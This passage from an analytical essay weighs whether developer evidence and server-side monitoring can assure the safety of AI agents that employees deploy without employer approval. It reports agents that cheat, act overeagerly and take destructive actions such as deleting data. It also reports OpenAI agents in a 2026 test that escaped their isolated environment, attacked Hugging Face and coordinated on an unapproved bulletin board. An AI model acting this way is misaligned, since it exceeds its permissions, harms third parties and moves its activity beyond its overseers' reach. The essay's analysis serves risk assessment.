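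Anthropic's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents shows that searches on this scale are possible, at least for a company's internal records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed some relevant transcripts, including those of one incident, so even a large search can miss incidents if it excludes the relevant records.

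Ordinary errors are harder to detect, because a wrong ledger entry looks the same to the developer as a right one. The developer also can't tell whether an employer approved the agent or whether the analyst wanted a particular message deleted. So although server-side monitoring can find some dangerous patterns in shadow agents, it can't replace a check by someone who knows what the work should look like.

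### Ordinary harm and catastrophe

The four-premise argument is strong for ordinary workplace harm, such as a wrong payment, a deleted folder or a leaked salary list. How bad the harm is depends mainly on the agent's permissions and data, which the developer doesn't control. The developer's evidence still matters, because a model that rarely cheats is a better starting point, but it leaves most of the employer's question unanswered.

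User reports also suggest that people usually encounter ordinary harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Overeagerness was the most common category, at 43.4%, and 17.2% involved destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, so the percentages apply only to the posted complaints.

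The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk. The assurances on biological weapons or large cyberattacks depend on what a model can do and on safeguards that work the same way for approved and unapproved customers. Protection against either danger would barely improve if the finance department approved the invoice agent. METR's collection also suggests that agents couldn't yet keep a rogue copy of themselves running against a determined effort to shut it down.

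Some of the most alarming incidents have happened at developers and professional testers, where models run without the usual safeguards. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Anthropic judges that the behaviour in its own four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is assessing its own model, but its judgement is consistent with the difference between a hacking exercise and office work such as processing invoices.

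Shadow agents could still weaken one part of a catastrophic-risk assessment. Anthropic's argument about customers' use relies partly on that use being lower in volume and more conservative than Anthropic's own use. That assumption becomes less reliable if employees run large numbers of agents with broad permissions and little supervision. Anthropic can measure the volume on its own servers even without knowing which agents employers approved, but it has much more difficulty seeing what permissions the agents have and how closely they are supervised.

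Open-weight models are the main exception, because the developer's safeguards and monitoring don't cover a copy on a laptop. If such a model became capable of helping with a catastrophe, the developer couldn't withdraw it. But anyone could download it, including people with no employer, so finding every shadow agent would remove only a small part of the danger.
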